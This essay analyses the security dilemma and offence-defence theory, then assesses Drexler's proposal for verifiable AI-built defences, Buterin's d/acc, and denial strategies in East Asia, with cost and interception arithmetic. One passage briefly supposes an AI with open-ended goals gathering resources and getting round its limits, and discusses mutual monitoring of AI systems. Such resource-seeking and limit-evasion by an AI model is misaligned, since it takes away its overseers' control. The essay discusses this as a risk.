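# Security without dominance: mutual, verifiable defences built with advanced AI

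## The security dilemma and the offence-defence balance

Some writers on advanced AI, most prominently the engineer Eric Drexler, propose that rival powers use it to build strong defences that each side can inspect. Each power would then be safe from attack without needing military supremacy. The proposal is meant to address the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they arm in turn.

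The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that because no higher authority protects states from one another, each has to worry that others will attack or dominate it, and so gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Herz called the result a vicious circle. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* treats the idea as basic material that any introductory course should cover.

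Most later work builds on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which contrasts states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. German ministers could worry about this even if no British minister intended it.

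Suppose two neighbouring countries of equal size both want only to keep what they have. One buys 200 tanks because it cannot know who will rule next door in ten years. The other can count the tanks but cannot check the motive, so it buys 250. The first government knows that its own tanks were for protection and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it reads the 250 as a sign of hostile plans and orders more. Both countries are now poorer and in more danger. Jervis found the same mistaken assumption in the American debate over NATO. At a hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new alliance, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary.

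Jervis compares the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which each of them wants most. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit still eats, while one who stays at his post alone gets nothing. Each will therefore stay only if he trusts the others to stay, and a well-fed hunter can risk trusting them more than a starving one can. In the same way, a country that could survive a betrayal or a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence before it arms. Making states harder to conquer therefore makes it easier for them to cooperate. Jervis notes one exception, which is that a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can exploit them from that position of safety.

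### The two variables

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. The second is distinguishability, which is whether an observer can tell weapons or forces meant for defence from those fit for attack. Fixed fortifications and tanks illustrate both.

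Suppose a country has spent $1 billion on a line of forts. The defence has the advantage if its neighbour must spend $3 billion on tanks and heavy mobile guns to break through, and the offence has it if $500 million is enough. This ratio affects how an arms race unfolds. Say a defender can cancel each dollar of new attacking power with 50 cents of its own. If one side adds $100 million of tanks, the other can restore its safety with $50 million. Even if that alarms the first side, it needs only $25 million to respond, and total spending levels off at about $200 million. If cancelling each dollar instead costs $1.50, the responses grow to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, with no limit on how large they can become. The figures here are invented, but the reasoning is Jervis's. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) develops it in a formal model that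 treats the balance as a parameter and tracks how the equilibrium changes with it.

The balance also affects whether states do better to strike or to wait with the forces they already have. European leaders in 1914 thought it was better to strike, because Bismarck's wars had been quick, with fairly small losses, and both sides believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation. At sea, the same governments prepared to defend themselves and waited, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out a disabling first strike.

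Whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones is a separate question from which are cheaper. A country with forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them poses little threat to others, because forts cannot cross a border. Tanks can be used to invade, but they can also stop other tanks. A well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut off the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940. To classify such weapons, Jervis asks whether each side would need them if the other had none. France would not have needed heavy armour if Germany had none, whereas Germany needed tanks to break the French lines however few tanks France had. Forts can also help an attacker, because they free its army to fight elsewhere. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to the day when fortifications in the west would keep France out, because the countries of Central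 Europe would then have to rethink their policies.

When observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, governments that want only safety can recognise each other. They also get warning of an attack, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, and a ban on those weapons is an obvious treaty for them to sign. Jervis argues that an advantage for the defence can only soften the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it", provided that defence is at least as potent as offence.

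### Four combinations

Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma remains, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

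In the doubly dangerous world, a government that wants only safety buys the same weapons as an aggressor, and attack is the best way to protect what it has. Arms races are likely, and the incentive to strike first turns crises into wars. Jervis knows of no perfect example, but Europe before 1914 comes close, although he concedes the theory cannot easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without fighting.

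Jervis thinks that in most of history, defence has had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces have looked alike. Each new regiment then adds more to its owner's security than it takes from the neighbour's, so rivals can react slowly and stay reasonably safe with modest forces. A state's intentions can't be inferred from the type of weapon it buys. The amount it spends is some indication, but a misleading one, since a frightened government also spends heavily.

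If attacking is cheap but offensive weapons are easy to recognise, a peaceful state can avoid frightening others by buying only defensive arms, but these give poor protection for the money. Neighbours have to watch each other closely for the first sign of offensive weapons, and if the attacker's advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may strike first.

When defence is both strong and recognisable, an aggressor reveals its intentions early and has little to gain. Borders would tend to stay where they are, which suits countries that are satisfied with what they hold and offers nothing to the rest. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in this position, the safest of the four worlds, in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood machine guns and trenches. On his reading, mistaken beliefs alone put it in the most dangerous world instead. This is hard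 to reconcile with his remark, a few pages earlier, that nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. His claim that the defence was strong is better supported, since the war itself demonstrated it.

### Denial and punishment

Armed forces can discourage an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial, such as building forts, convinces potential attackers that an attack would fail. Deterrence by punishment, such as aiming nuclear missiles at cities, convinces them that even if the attack succeeded, the victim would retaliate with more harm than they could bear.

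Nuclear powers keep the peace by threatening punishment because they cannot stop an attack. Jervis reports general agreement that no defence against nuclear weapons is possible, and he calls this a triumph of deterrence, since an attacker who could easily destroy his enemy would be destroyed in turn. Each side needs a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate, which missiles on hidden submarines provide. As with a strong defence, both sides can be secure at once, neither gains by striking first, and small sums spent on protecting the retaliatory force offset large sums spent on threatening it. In 1978 the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

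Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offence and defence. A state that could shield its own cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so a shield counts as an offensive weapon. Concern about this was one reason for the 1970s agreements that limited missile defences. The threat of retaliation also protects a homeland far more convincingly than it protects distant allies or minor interests, and it leaves room for violence below the nuclear threshold. It works only while each government believes that the other would accept a high risk of total destruction rather than give way.

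Drexler's proposal depends on denial, and one objection is that denial costs too much. *The Myth of the Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, an essay in the *Security and Strategy Journal*, argues that the threat of punishment deters just as well for a fraction of the money. If so, even states that want only security have good reason to buy offensive weapons. The essay takes this argument from the economics of crime, but the analogy is loose because courts, unlike states, do not expect those they punish to retaliate. Still, advocates of any scheme for mutual defence have to show that it costs less than retaliation or explain why governments would pay more for it.

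### The dispute over the theory

Critics have challenged almost every part of this framework. The fullest account of the debate for a general reader is *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001). Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, had already defended the theory in print but concedes much to its critics.

Lynn-Jones concedes most on measurement, accepting that nobody can read the offence-defence balance off a list of weapons because it depends on how commanders use them. He compares it to inflation, which governments track with an arbitrary basket of goods because even an arbitrary yardstick shows a trend. In the similar yardstick he imagines, the US Army would each year give a defending commander at its training centre in California a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons on the market. The attacker would get more and more money until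 he won, say, 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and the sum he needed would measure that year's balance. The exercise would track only technology, however, and skill, power and political culture may count for more in real wars. Stephen Biddle argues that the way armies use their forces decides the outcome, including whether attackers disperse, hide and suppress enemy fire, and whether defenders keep a mobile reserve. Lynn-Jones replies that observers can hardly gauge such skill until an army has fought.

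Others have tried to defend the concept by defining it more broadly. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and tests the claim on Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789 and ancient China. His balance includes geography, doctrine, alliances and the popularity of regimes as well as technology, and he estimates their combined effect himself. Richard Betts called the result a "gross megavariable". In Lynn-Jones's example of how this can go wrong, Germany overrated the offence in diplomacy before the Second World War, while other powers overrated the defence in battle. Van Evera lets these errors cancel out and codes beliefs as close to reality, though nearly all of them were mistaken.

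Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They assess it for one pair of states at a time and assume that both choose their forces well. In an exchange of letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), critics objected that the ratio ignores how the two sides' choices interact in war. Lynn-Jones advises using whichever definition suits the question rather than looking for a single balance. For a proposal about particular rivals and defences, the ratio for a given pair of states is the useful one.

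Many critics deny that weapons can be divided into offensive and defensive kinds. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet its attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without them. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked between the wars that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, replied that some cases are clear even if the line is blurred. Lynn-Jones gives bridging equipment as a modern example, since its main use is to get an attacker across rivers in enemy territory. But his main defence of the theory is that it does not need the distinction, because the balance concerns the relative cost of attacking and defending. This argument saves the balance but gives up much of what Jervis thought most valuable, because a state can prove its good intentions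 through its choice of forces only if offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. Lynn-Jones admits that it is unclear whether any state has ever successfully proved its intentions this way.

Leaders also misjudge the balance, in both directions. In 1914 generals believed that attackers had the advantage, but machine guns favoured the defence. In 1939 Britain and France, remembering that war, relied on defence while Germany worked on ways round it. Defenders of the theory answer that leaders' beliefs about the balance can be studied as a variable too, and are often easier to document than the real balance. They add that better estimates might prevent wars. That argument has some force for 1914, when a correct estimate would have favoured waiting, but less for 1939, because Hitler was not seeking security.

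Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, argue that security is so scarce, and the intentions of others so changeable, that a prudent state will often expand when it can. If they are right, rivals with sound defences would keep looking for an advantage. Defensive realists, among them Van Evera and Glaser, reply that this depends on conditions, and that where conquest is hard, a defensive strategy is often the safest choice. Jervis accepts that his theory helps only states content with the status quo. He partly blames the disaster of the 1930s on Britain's sensitivity to the security dilemma, which led it to treat an aggressor as a state acting out of fear.

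Statistical tests have not settled the argument over offence-defence theory. Several critics found that it fails to predict who wins battles or how often wars occur. According to Brett Morris's review of the collection *Offense, Defense, and War* (2005), Karen Adams found in it that the theory does reasonably well for conflicts between great powers but poorly for lesser states. The nuclear age should be the theory's best case, since most proponents hold that secure retaliatory forces gave defence a large advantage. The superpowers did avoid fighting each other directly, but they also ran a long nuclear and conventional arms race, which Lynn-Jones points out would seem unnecessary if defence had such an advantage.

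## The proposal: strong defences, built with AI and open to inspection

Drexler wants rival powers to end up in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defence is strong and easy to recognise. Best known for his early work on nanotechnology, he has developed the argument since 2018, first in a talk and then in a series of online articles called *AI Prospects*. He claims that advanced AI will let states build defensive systems so quickly and in such numbers that attack becomes pointless. The same technology would let each state check what the others have built.

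In the talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler spent more time on wealth than on weapons. He asked how the incentive to fight would change if AI raised total resources a thousandfold. Suppose two countries each hold half of all resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one country takes 90 per cent of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90 per cent, the other still ends up with two hundred times what it had.

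Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the last. An equal split of the thousandfold total then gives each country about ten doublings, and taking 90 per cent gives just under eleven. The gain from taking 90 per cent instead of half is a little under one doubling, the same as it would be without growth, but there is now far more to lose. If a failed grab would leave a country with only its present holdings, it would need to be about 92 per cent sure of success before trying. The growth and the shares are Drexler's figures, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

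*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the written version, adds the condition that leaders must see the whole expansion as a single decision. If growth arrives in steps, each step looks like the 50 per cent case, where grabbing is the better strategy. Drexler also acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of the series, he grants that abundance gives rivals a motive to cooperate but does not make them safe. A country that has grown two hundred times richer can still lose a war to one that has grown eighteen hundred times richer.

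### AI as a resource

The proposal assumes that governments can direct very capable AI much as they direct factories or research budgets. In 2018 Drexler described AI as a set of services, each performing a bounded task in bounded time. Research and development is a collection of such tasks, so AI can speed up the development of more AI. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls AI a resource and rejects the usual picture of a single machine that learns, forms goals and acts on them.

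He models control of this resource on how large organisations already work. Some teams draw up plans and others criticise them, officials choose, units carry out limited assignments, and reviewers check the results. People reached the Moon this way although nobody understood the whole project. Drexler would put AI systems into each of these roles, but people would choose the plans with advice from other AI systems. He argues that because rival systems and monitors check each other's work, the whole can be reliable even if some parts are not.

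Drexler accepts that an AI system with open-ended goals would tend to gather resources and might get round the limits on it. He argues that such goals come from design choices and that high capability does not require them. Even if he is right, the outcome depends on the people who make those choices, and he concedes that somebody may build systems with such goals. A state racing to finish its defences before a rival would also have reason to cut back on reviews.

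This resource would give governments implementation capacity, Drexler's term for the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and at scale. *The Platform* divides the work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can speed up all five. AI systems can propose and compare designs, test prototypes, set up the finished equipment and spot faults once it is in use. For production, Drexler cites machines that assemble more than 300 million units of a single product a year. These machines are complex and can make nothing else, so they suit only a few goods. If AI made them cheap to engineer, a state could mass-produce almost anything it needed, including more of the machines.

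### Defensive stability

Drexler would use this capacity to reach defensive stability, in which each side's defences can defeat the other's attack and both sides know it. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he proposes that rivals coordinate to deploy defensive systems on a huge scale and verify one another's systems. He expects this to neutralise existing offensive weapons and prevent anyone from fielding new ones. His argument depends on building far more defences than there are weapons to stop, and does not require defence to be inherently cheaper than offence. He would have governments keep competing for now while preparing plans for a late switch to coordinated defence.

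Verification would rely on structured transparency, arrangements that reveal agreed facts to agreed parties and keep the rest secret. Drexler's *Security without dystopia* (2024) presents it as a way to detect threats without mass surveillance. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he grants that verification may not be strictly necessary, since nuclear deterrence has held, but he argues that deterrence is fragile and that its failure would be a catastrophe.

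In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), an article about pressing a reluctant rival into such an arrangement, Drexler argues that AI moves states from the most dangerous of Jervis's combinations towards the safest. AI-designed defences would shift the balance towards defence, and verification systems would make defensive forces distinguishable from offensive ones. He concludes that the remaining obstacles are institutional.

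If Jervis was right that states have mostly lacked a way to recognise defences, rather than the defences themselves, verification would do more for peace than new defensive weapons. Jervis's forts are recognisably defensive because they cannot move, but Drexler's defences would include "precisely constrained weapon systems", and an engineer who can add a constraint may also be able to remove it. If the constraint is in the software, inspectors have to examine the code as well as count the weapons, and examine it again after every update. Implementation capacity makes this harder, because a state that can adapt its defences within weeks may be able to turn them into something else just as fast.

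### Uncertainty and the order of capabilities

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler explains why rivals might want a way out of the race. Nobody can know what the next generation of AI will do, whether a shortage of computing power will hold it back, or what a rival has secretly developed or stolen. His example of such secrecy is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. The outcome of a war between AI-directed forces is also hard to predict, and armies have often been wrong about new weapons such as tanks and machine guns. Even if states could predict the outcome, one that expected to lose might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

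Drexler is more confident about the long run than about next year. He expects the important capabilities to arrive in a rough order, mainly because each depends on earlier ones:

| Capability | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| Provably secure software | AI is already improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems |
| Structured transparency | It needs software that both sides can trust |
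| Enormous productive capacity | Manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensor networks |
| New systems designed, deployed and adapted at scale | Deployment has to wait for the factories |
| Verifiably defensive forces in overwhelming numbers | They need everything above |

Provably secure software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A checking program either accepts the proof or rejects it, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote the code. Drexler thinks very fast progress could compress the sequence into a short time without changing its order.

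This sequence leaves out offensive weapons. Making them requires the factories but not the transparency, so a state could mass-produce them before anyone had verified defences in quantity. Drexler accepts that an early phase of offensive competition is likely and hopes it will build the industrial base for a later turn to defence.

Drexler's argument from uncertainty also applies to his own proposal. If a government cannot predict how AI-directed forces would fare in battle, it cannot know whether its defences would hold. Drexler replies that advanced AI will provide a very high minimum of capability, whatever path its development takes. But if both attacker and defender reach that minimum, that does not settle which would have the advantage. Inspection would help more, because a state that knows what the other side has also knows what it must be able to stop.

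### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. Defence can outmatch offence when both sides use AI to build at scale.
2. Observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.
3. Each side can check the other's compliance without exposing secrets that would help an attacker.
4. Rivals would prefer mutual security to a bid for supremacy, and could reach it without giving either of them a reason to strike on the way.
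5. The defences would not fail, and nobody would turn them on the societies they protect.

The proposal could partly fail. If only one of the first two premises held, states would be in one of Jervis's two middle worlds, and either may be better than the worst world. But if the fifth premise failed, people could be worse off than if nobody had built the defences.

Drexler argues at length that rivals would want the arrangement, but says much less about whether the defences would work. In these articles he describes no interceptor or force structure and does not estimate the cost of stopping an attack. He explains in another footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* that any attractive option would be as complex as other systems that span a whole society. He offers what he calls a truism instead of a design: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, even if nobody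 could stop an engineered pandemic once it had started, AI that monitored gene synthesis everywhere could prevent anyone from making the organism.

Getting defences "properly positioned" is difficult because an attacker would have advanced AI too, and could choose the time and place. The pandemic example works only if somebody watches every laboratory that can synthesise genes and has the power to intervene. Drexler says that this suggests "dystopian prospects", and that any realistic way of governing such power will itself need advanced AI.

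His method also explains some of the missing detail, because he assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require, without forecasting that it will happen. He also considers his audience. In the 2018 talk he distinguished technologies that physics and engineering allow from those that policymakers find credible, and he put "absolute defensive stability" only in the first group. He advised working from assumptions that serious people would already discuss, such as wider automation and cheaper solar power. Readers can then follow the strategy without accepting his more ambitious technological ideas, such as atomically precise manufacturing, but military planners have nothing to test or cost.

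### d/acc: defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants to speed up defensive technology, but he has much less faith in governments. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Developers would choose technologies that help people protect themselves from physical attack, disease, hacking and false information, and would avoid any that give more power to a central authority. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest, or by somebody who poses as a protector.

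He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Within a day of the virus being sequenced, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special and rely on filtered indoor air. About 60 per cent wear a mask when the tester finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

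Air filters and vaccines don't frighten neighbouring countries, so d/acc largely avoids the problem of recognising defensive forces. A country can adopt such measures alone, without a treaty or inspectors. Buterin also deals more directly than Drexler with the danger that those who provide protection become a threat themselves. He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, whereas Drexler would give defence contractors and intelligence agencies larger roles.

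d/acc has much less to offer two nuclear powers facing each other. Buterin includes physical defence, but the measures he describes in most detail protect people from disease and hackers, and a country with clean air and secure computers can still fear its neighbour's missiles. Nor does he do without central control entirely. If he became convinced that liability law was not enough, he would want industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed an approval every week. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. That would need at least as much international agreement as Drexler's scheme.

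Like Drexler, Buterin expects AI to make defences quick to deploy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. He argues that an economy efficient enough to develop nanobots could also install real-time virus sequencing widely enough to expose a quietly spreading biological weapon. This argument counters a scenario that gives attackers every advantage, but it does not show that defenders would install the sensors before an attacker used the weapon.

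### Denial in East Asia

*Defensive Defense* (Gholz, Friedman and Gjoza, 2019) makes a case for defence that needs no advanced AI. It starts from American war plans for the western Pacific that would have US forces operate close to China's coast and strike thousands of military sites on the mainland. The paper argues that China can counter these forces for less than they cost, because it fights from home, and that the plans look to Beijing like preparations for a first strike, so China arms further. In a war, such strikes might hit systems that China needs to control its nuclear weapons, and its leaders might use the weapons for fear of losing them.

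Gholz and colleagues propose that Japan, Taiwan and South Korea buy the kind of equipment that already protects China's coast: mobile anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, plentiful sensors, decoys and hardened communications. American forces would support them from outside the range of China's main defences, for example from the sea east of Taiwan. In wartime neither side could safely use the waters between them. The United States would lose the ability to attack China without heavy losses. Gholz and colleagues consider this no great loss, since China's ability to defend itself threatens American security only if that security depends on being able to attack China.

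Defenders should have the advantage against an invasion by sea. Ships and aircraft stand out against sea and sky, while a launcher on a truck can hide among hills. An attacker has to carry its fuel and ammunition a long way, and its fleet has to converge on the few beaches where troops can land. The curvature of the earth limits how far coastal radar can see, so missiles that depend on it are of little use for distant conquests. Observers therefore have a physical reason to regard these missiles as defensive, without inspecting any software.

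Some American analysts answer that Chinese missiles could keep US forces away while China invaded Taiwan, much as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered its attack in 1973. *Defensive Defense* replies that those missiles would not give China a quick victory over Taiwan's own defences. This argument is less convincing for Taiwan than for Japan, because Taiwan is close enough for China to fire on it from the mainland. The paper accepts that Chinese missiles could destroy most fixed targets in Taiwan, and relies on the island's size and rugged terrain to hide mobile ones.

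Unlike Drexler, they say which weapons they mean and who should buy them, but their plan includes no inspections, no limits on Chinese forces and no protection against nuclear missiles. The Quincy Institute's *Active Denial* sets out a similar strategy and adds diplomacy with Beijing. It estimates that the changes would save about $75 billion a year by 2035, or 10 per cent of the projected cost of a Trump administration defence plan. Some of the saving comes from trimming ground forces, so the figure does not show what denial itself would cost.

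## Whether defence can outmatch offence when both sides build at scale

Comparing costs is one way to test Drexler's first premise, that defence can outmatch offence when both sides use AI to build in bulk. The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping one attacking weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. If the ratio is below one, a defender can stop each new weapon for less than the attacker paid for it, but if it is above one, an attacker with similar resources can wear the defender down by building more.

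### The arithmetic of interception

Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 drones that cost $35,000 each, or $35 million in all, and the defender fires two interceptors at every drone. If an interceptor costs $2,500, the defence costs $5 million, a seventh as much as the attack. If it costs $4 million, the defence costs $8 billion, about 229 times as much as the attack. The two sides spend the same amount when an interceptor costs $17,500. These prices are assumptions, but armies in recent wars have fired both cheap and very expensive interceptors at drones.

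If a defender sends two interceptors at each of 1,000 drones, and each interceptor hits with probability 0.9, both will miss about one drone in a hundred, so about 10 will get through. If the probability is 0.8, about 40 will get through and do roughly four times the damage.

A country can absorb ten drones that might each wreck a building, but ten nuclear warheads could destroy ten cities. If a defender fired four interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads, and each interceptor had a 0.9 chance of hitting, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one warhead got through. The real chance would probably be higher, because this calculation treats every shot as independent, and a decoy or software fault that defeats the first interceptor will probably defeat the other three.

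The calculation also assumes that the defender can fire 2,000 interceptors before the drones arrive. An attacker can saturate the defence by sending more weapons at once than it can engage. If the launchers can engage only 600 drones in the time available, at least 400 get through, however cheap and accurate the interceptors are.

### How the balance changes with scale

In Drexler's scenario, both sides would build far more than they do now. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the cost ratio at which attack offsets defence often changes as both sides spend more. Many earlier writers treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attacking forces offsets $1 million of defences, $6 million must offset $2 million.

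Their model of a ground invasion explains why. In this example, a border has ten mountain passes. At most 10,000 troops from each side can usefully fight in one pass, and attackers need a two-to-one advantage there to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. The table applies the model's formula to these invented numbers, with armies of equal size.

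| Troops on each side | Defenders in each pass | Passes attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

While both armies are small, growth helps the attacker, which can send more troops through thinly held passes. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every pass, the attacker has no weak point left. The model assumes that all passes are alike and that no reinforcements arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe still find the pattern when they relax these assumptions in an appendix, and Stephen Biddle and colleagues find it with a far more detailed model.

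Their historical example is the Maginot Line. France fortified part of its eastern border but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round it. They suggest the war might have gone better for the defence if both sides had had twice the resources. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany guard many possible landing sites, and so outnumbered the defenders on the Normandy beaches. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany could have held every plausible site. If both had had much smaller forces, the Allies might not have been able to land an army big enough to matter. Nobody can test either claim, but both fit the mechanism.

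Secret flaws in software follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an attacker can use only those that the defender has not found. If each side finds two at random, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. The average rises to 2.5 when each finds five, and falls to zero when the defender finds all ten. The model leaves out flaws that programmers introduce later. It also assumes that the two sides search independently, but similar automated tools may find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

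Defenders benefit from scale in the end only if they can cover every route an attacker might take, and if full cover actually stops an attack on that route. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. They use a simple model from a textbook on combat, in which the expected number of hits on the target is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. With 1,000 missiles, 2,000 interceptors, P at 0.9 and Q at 1, the answer is the 10 calculated above. If both sides double their forces, it is 20, and it keeps rising in proportion. In principle a defender could fill the sky with so many interceptors that no missile could pass, but interceptors get in one another's way and may destroy each other first.

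A large enough swarm of defensive drones, however, might close off the airspace, because each drone can hover near its target, coordinate with others and go after several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

A defender may be able to afford to keep up even when growth favours the attacker. If each interceptor hits with probability 0.9, the defender needs one more interceptor per drone each time the attack grows tenfold, to keep the number of drones that get through at 10. Against 10,000 drones, it needs 30,000 interceptors. At $2,500 each, these would cost $75 million, while the drones cost $350 million. Interceptors at $4 million each would cost $120 billion.

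In this analysis, AI and robotics affect the balance mainly by letting both sides deploy more of what they already have. This is close to Drexler's idea of implementation capacity, but it raises a problem for his view. If AI lets both armies in the example grow from 10,000 to 20,000, the defender is worse off than before. The defender becomes safe only after a much larger expansion, and attackers may have their best opportunity during that buildup.

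### What a partial shift towards defence would do

Dafoe, Trager and Daniel Bressler reached a related conclusion using a model in which two identical states divide their resources between consumption and arms each year, and either can attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner keeps everything and never has to arm again. One number sets the balance between offence and defence. When it is one-third, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, and when it is three, the defender needs three times the attacker's.

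When defence has a large advantage, states can deter an attack with small forces and little spending. As the advantage shrinks, each state has to spend more to deter the other. Eventually neither can arm enough for deterrence, and they fight. The expense of staying armed also gives them a reason to fight, since victory would end that expense. Trager and his co-authors cite Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1 per cent of national product in 1933 to 20 per cent in 1938. They accept that Hitler wanted conquest anyway, but report the historian Adam Tooze's view that rearmament on this scale made peace increasingly hard to sustain.

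States spend most on war when neither offence nor defence has the advantage, because an extra unit of arms then does most to improve the odds. Wars also last longer in this case than when offence has the advantage. In the model, an evenly balanced operation ends in stalemate half the time, so a war takes two operations on average, compared with 1.1 when offence has a tenfold advantage. A strong attacker wins quickly, and the conquered territory then has one ruler and no arms race. In sixteenth-century Japan, Toyotomi Hideyoshi used siege cannon to take castles that had protected rival warlords for generations, and unification led to more than two centuries of peace.

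Welfare is therefore U-shaped. It is highest when defence has a strong advantage, lowest when the two are balanced, and somewhat higher again when offence has a strong advantage. If AI first gave offence a strong advantage and new defences then removed only part of it, the two states could end up worse off than without those defences. From an even balance, any shift towards defence would help. Drexler expects an early phase of offensive competition, so this model gives him reason to worry about a defensive build-up that stops partway.

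Even a real defensive advantage does not guarantee peace. In the model, states attack against the odds if the prize for winning is large enough. Leaders also misjudge the odds. Trager and his co-authors list six invasions that attackers expected to win quickly but that became long wars of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's on Iran in 1980.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If each side would lose more than it gained even from a certain victory, neither attacks, whatever the offence-defence balance. This condition probably holds for many pairs of states today. An effective missile shield would weaken this restraint. If it cast doubt on retaliation without making attack hopeless, it could bring nuclear rivals back into the range where the U-shape applies.

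The model is a weak guide to Drexler's proposal in one respect, because it gives each state a single stock of arms for both attack and defence. Defences that could not be used to attack would make their owner safer without forcing its neighbour to spend more. The version that Trager and his co-authors posted in October 2024 had also not been peer reviewed. It ranks conquest above an armed peace by counting only consumption and the value of territory, and they acknowledge that unification can entrench a bad regime.

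### Building more defences than there are weapons

Drexler thinks it is misleading to ask whether a technology favours defence. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he objects that the question assumes attack and defence are on roughly the same scale, when "massive asymmetries will become feasible". Each side could build a huge surplus of defences while both kept few offensive weapons.

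The interception example shows how much a limit on the attacker's weapons could achieve. Suppose a treaty holds the attacker to 1,000 drones. On average, 10 get through if the defender fires two interceptors at each drone, one if it fires three, and 0.1 if it fires four. At $4 million each, 4,000 interceptors cost $16 billion, more than 450 times the $35 million cost of the drones. But a rich country could pay that once and be safe for as long as the limit held.

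Now suppose the rival secretly builds 9,000 more drones for $315 million. The defender's 4,000 interceptors can engage 4,000 of the 10,000 drones once each, and about 6,400 drones get through. Restoring four interceptors per drone would cost the defender another $144 billion. With $2,500 interceptors, it would cost only another $90 million, less than the rival spent on cheating, but the defender would still have to discover the new drones in time to build the interceptors.

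The first premise therefore depends more on verification when interceptors are expensive, because the defence then works only while the limit holds, and the defender has to be able to see that it is holding. If interceptors are cheap, a defender can tolerate some cheating and out-build an attacker.

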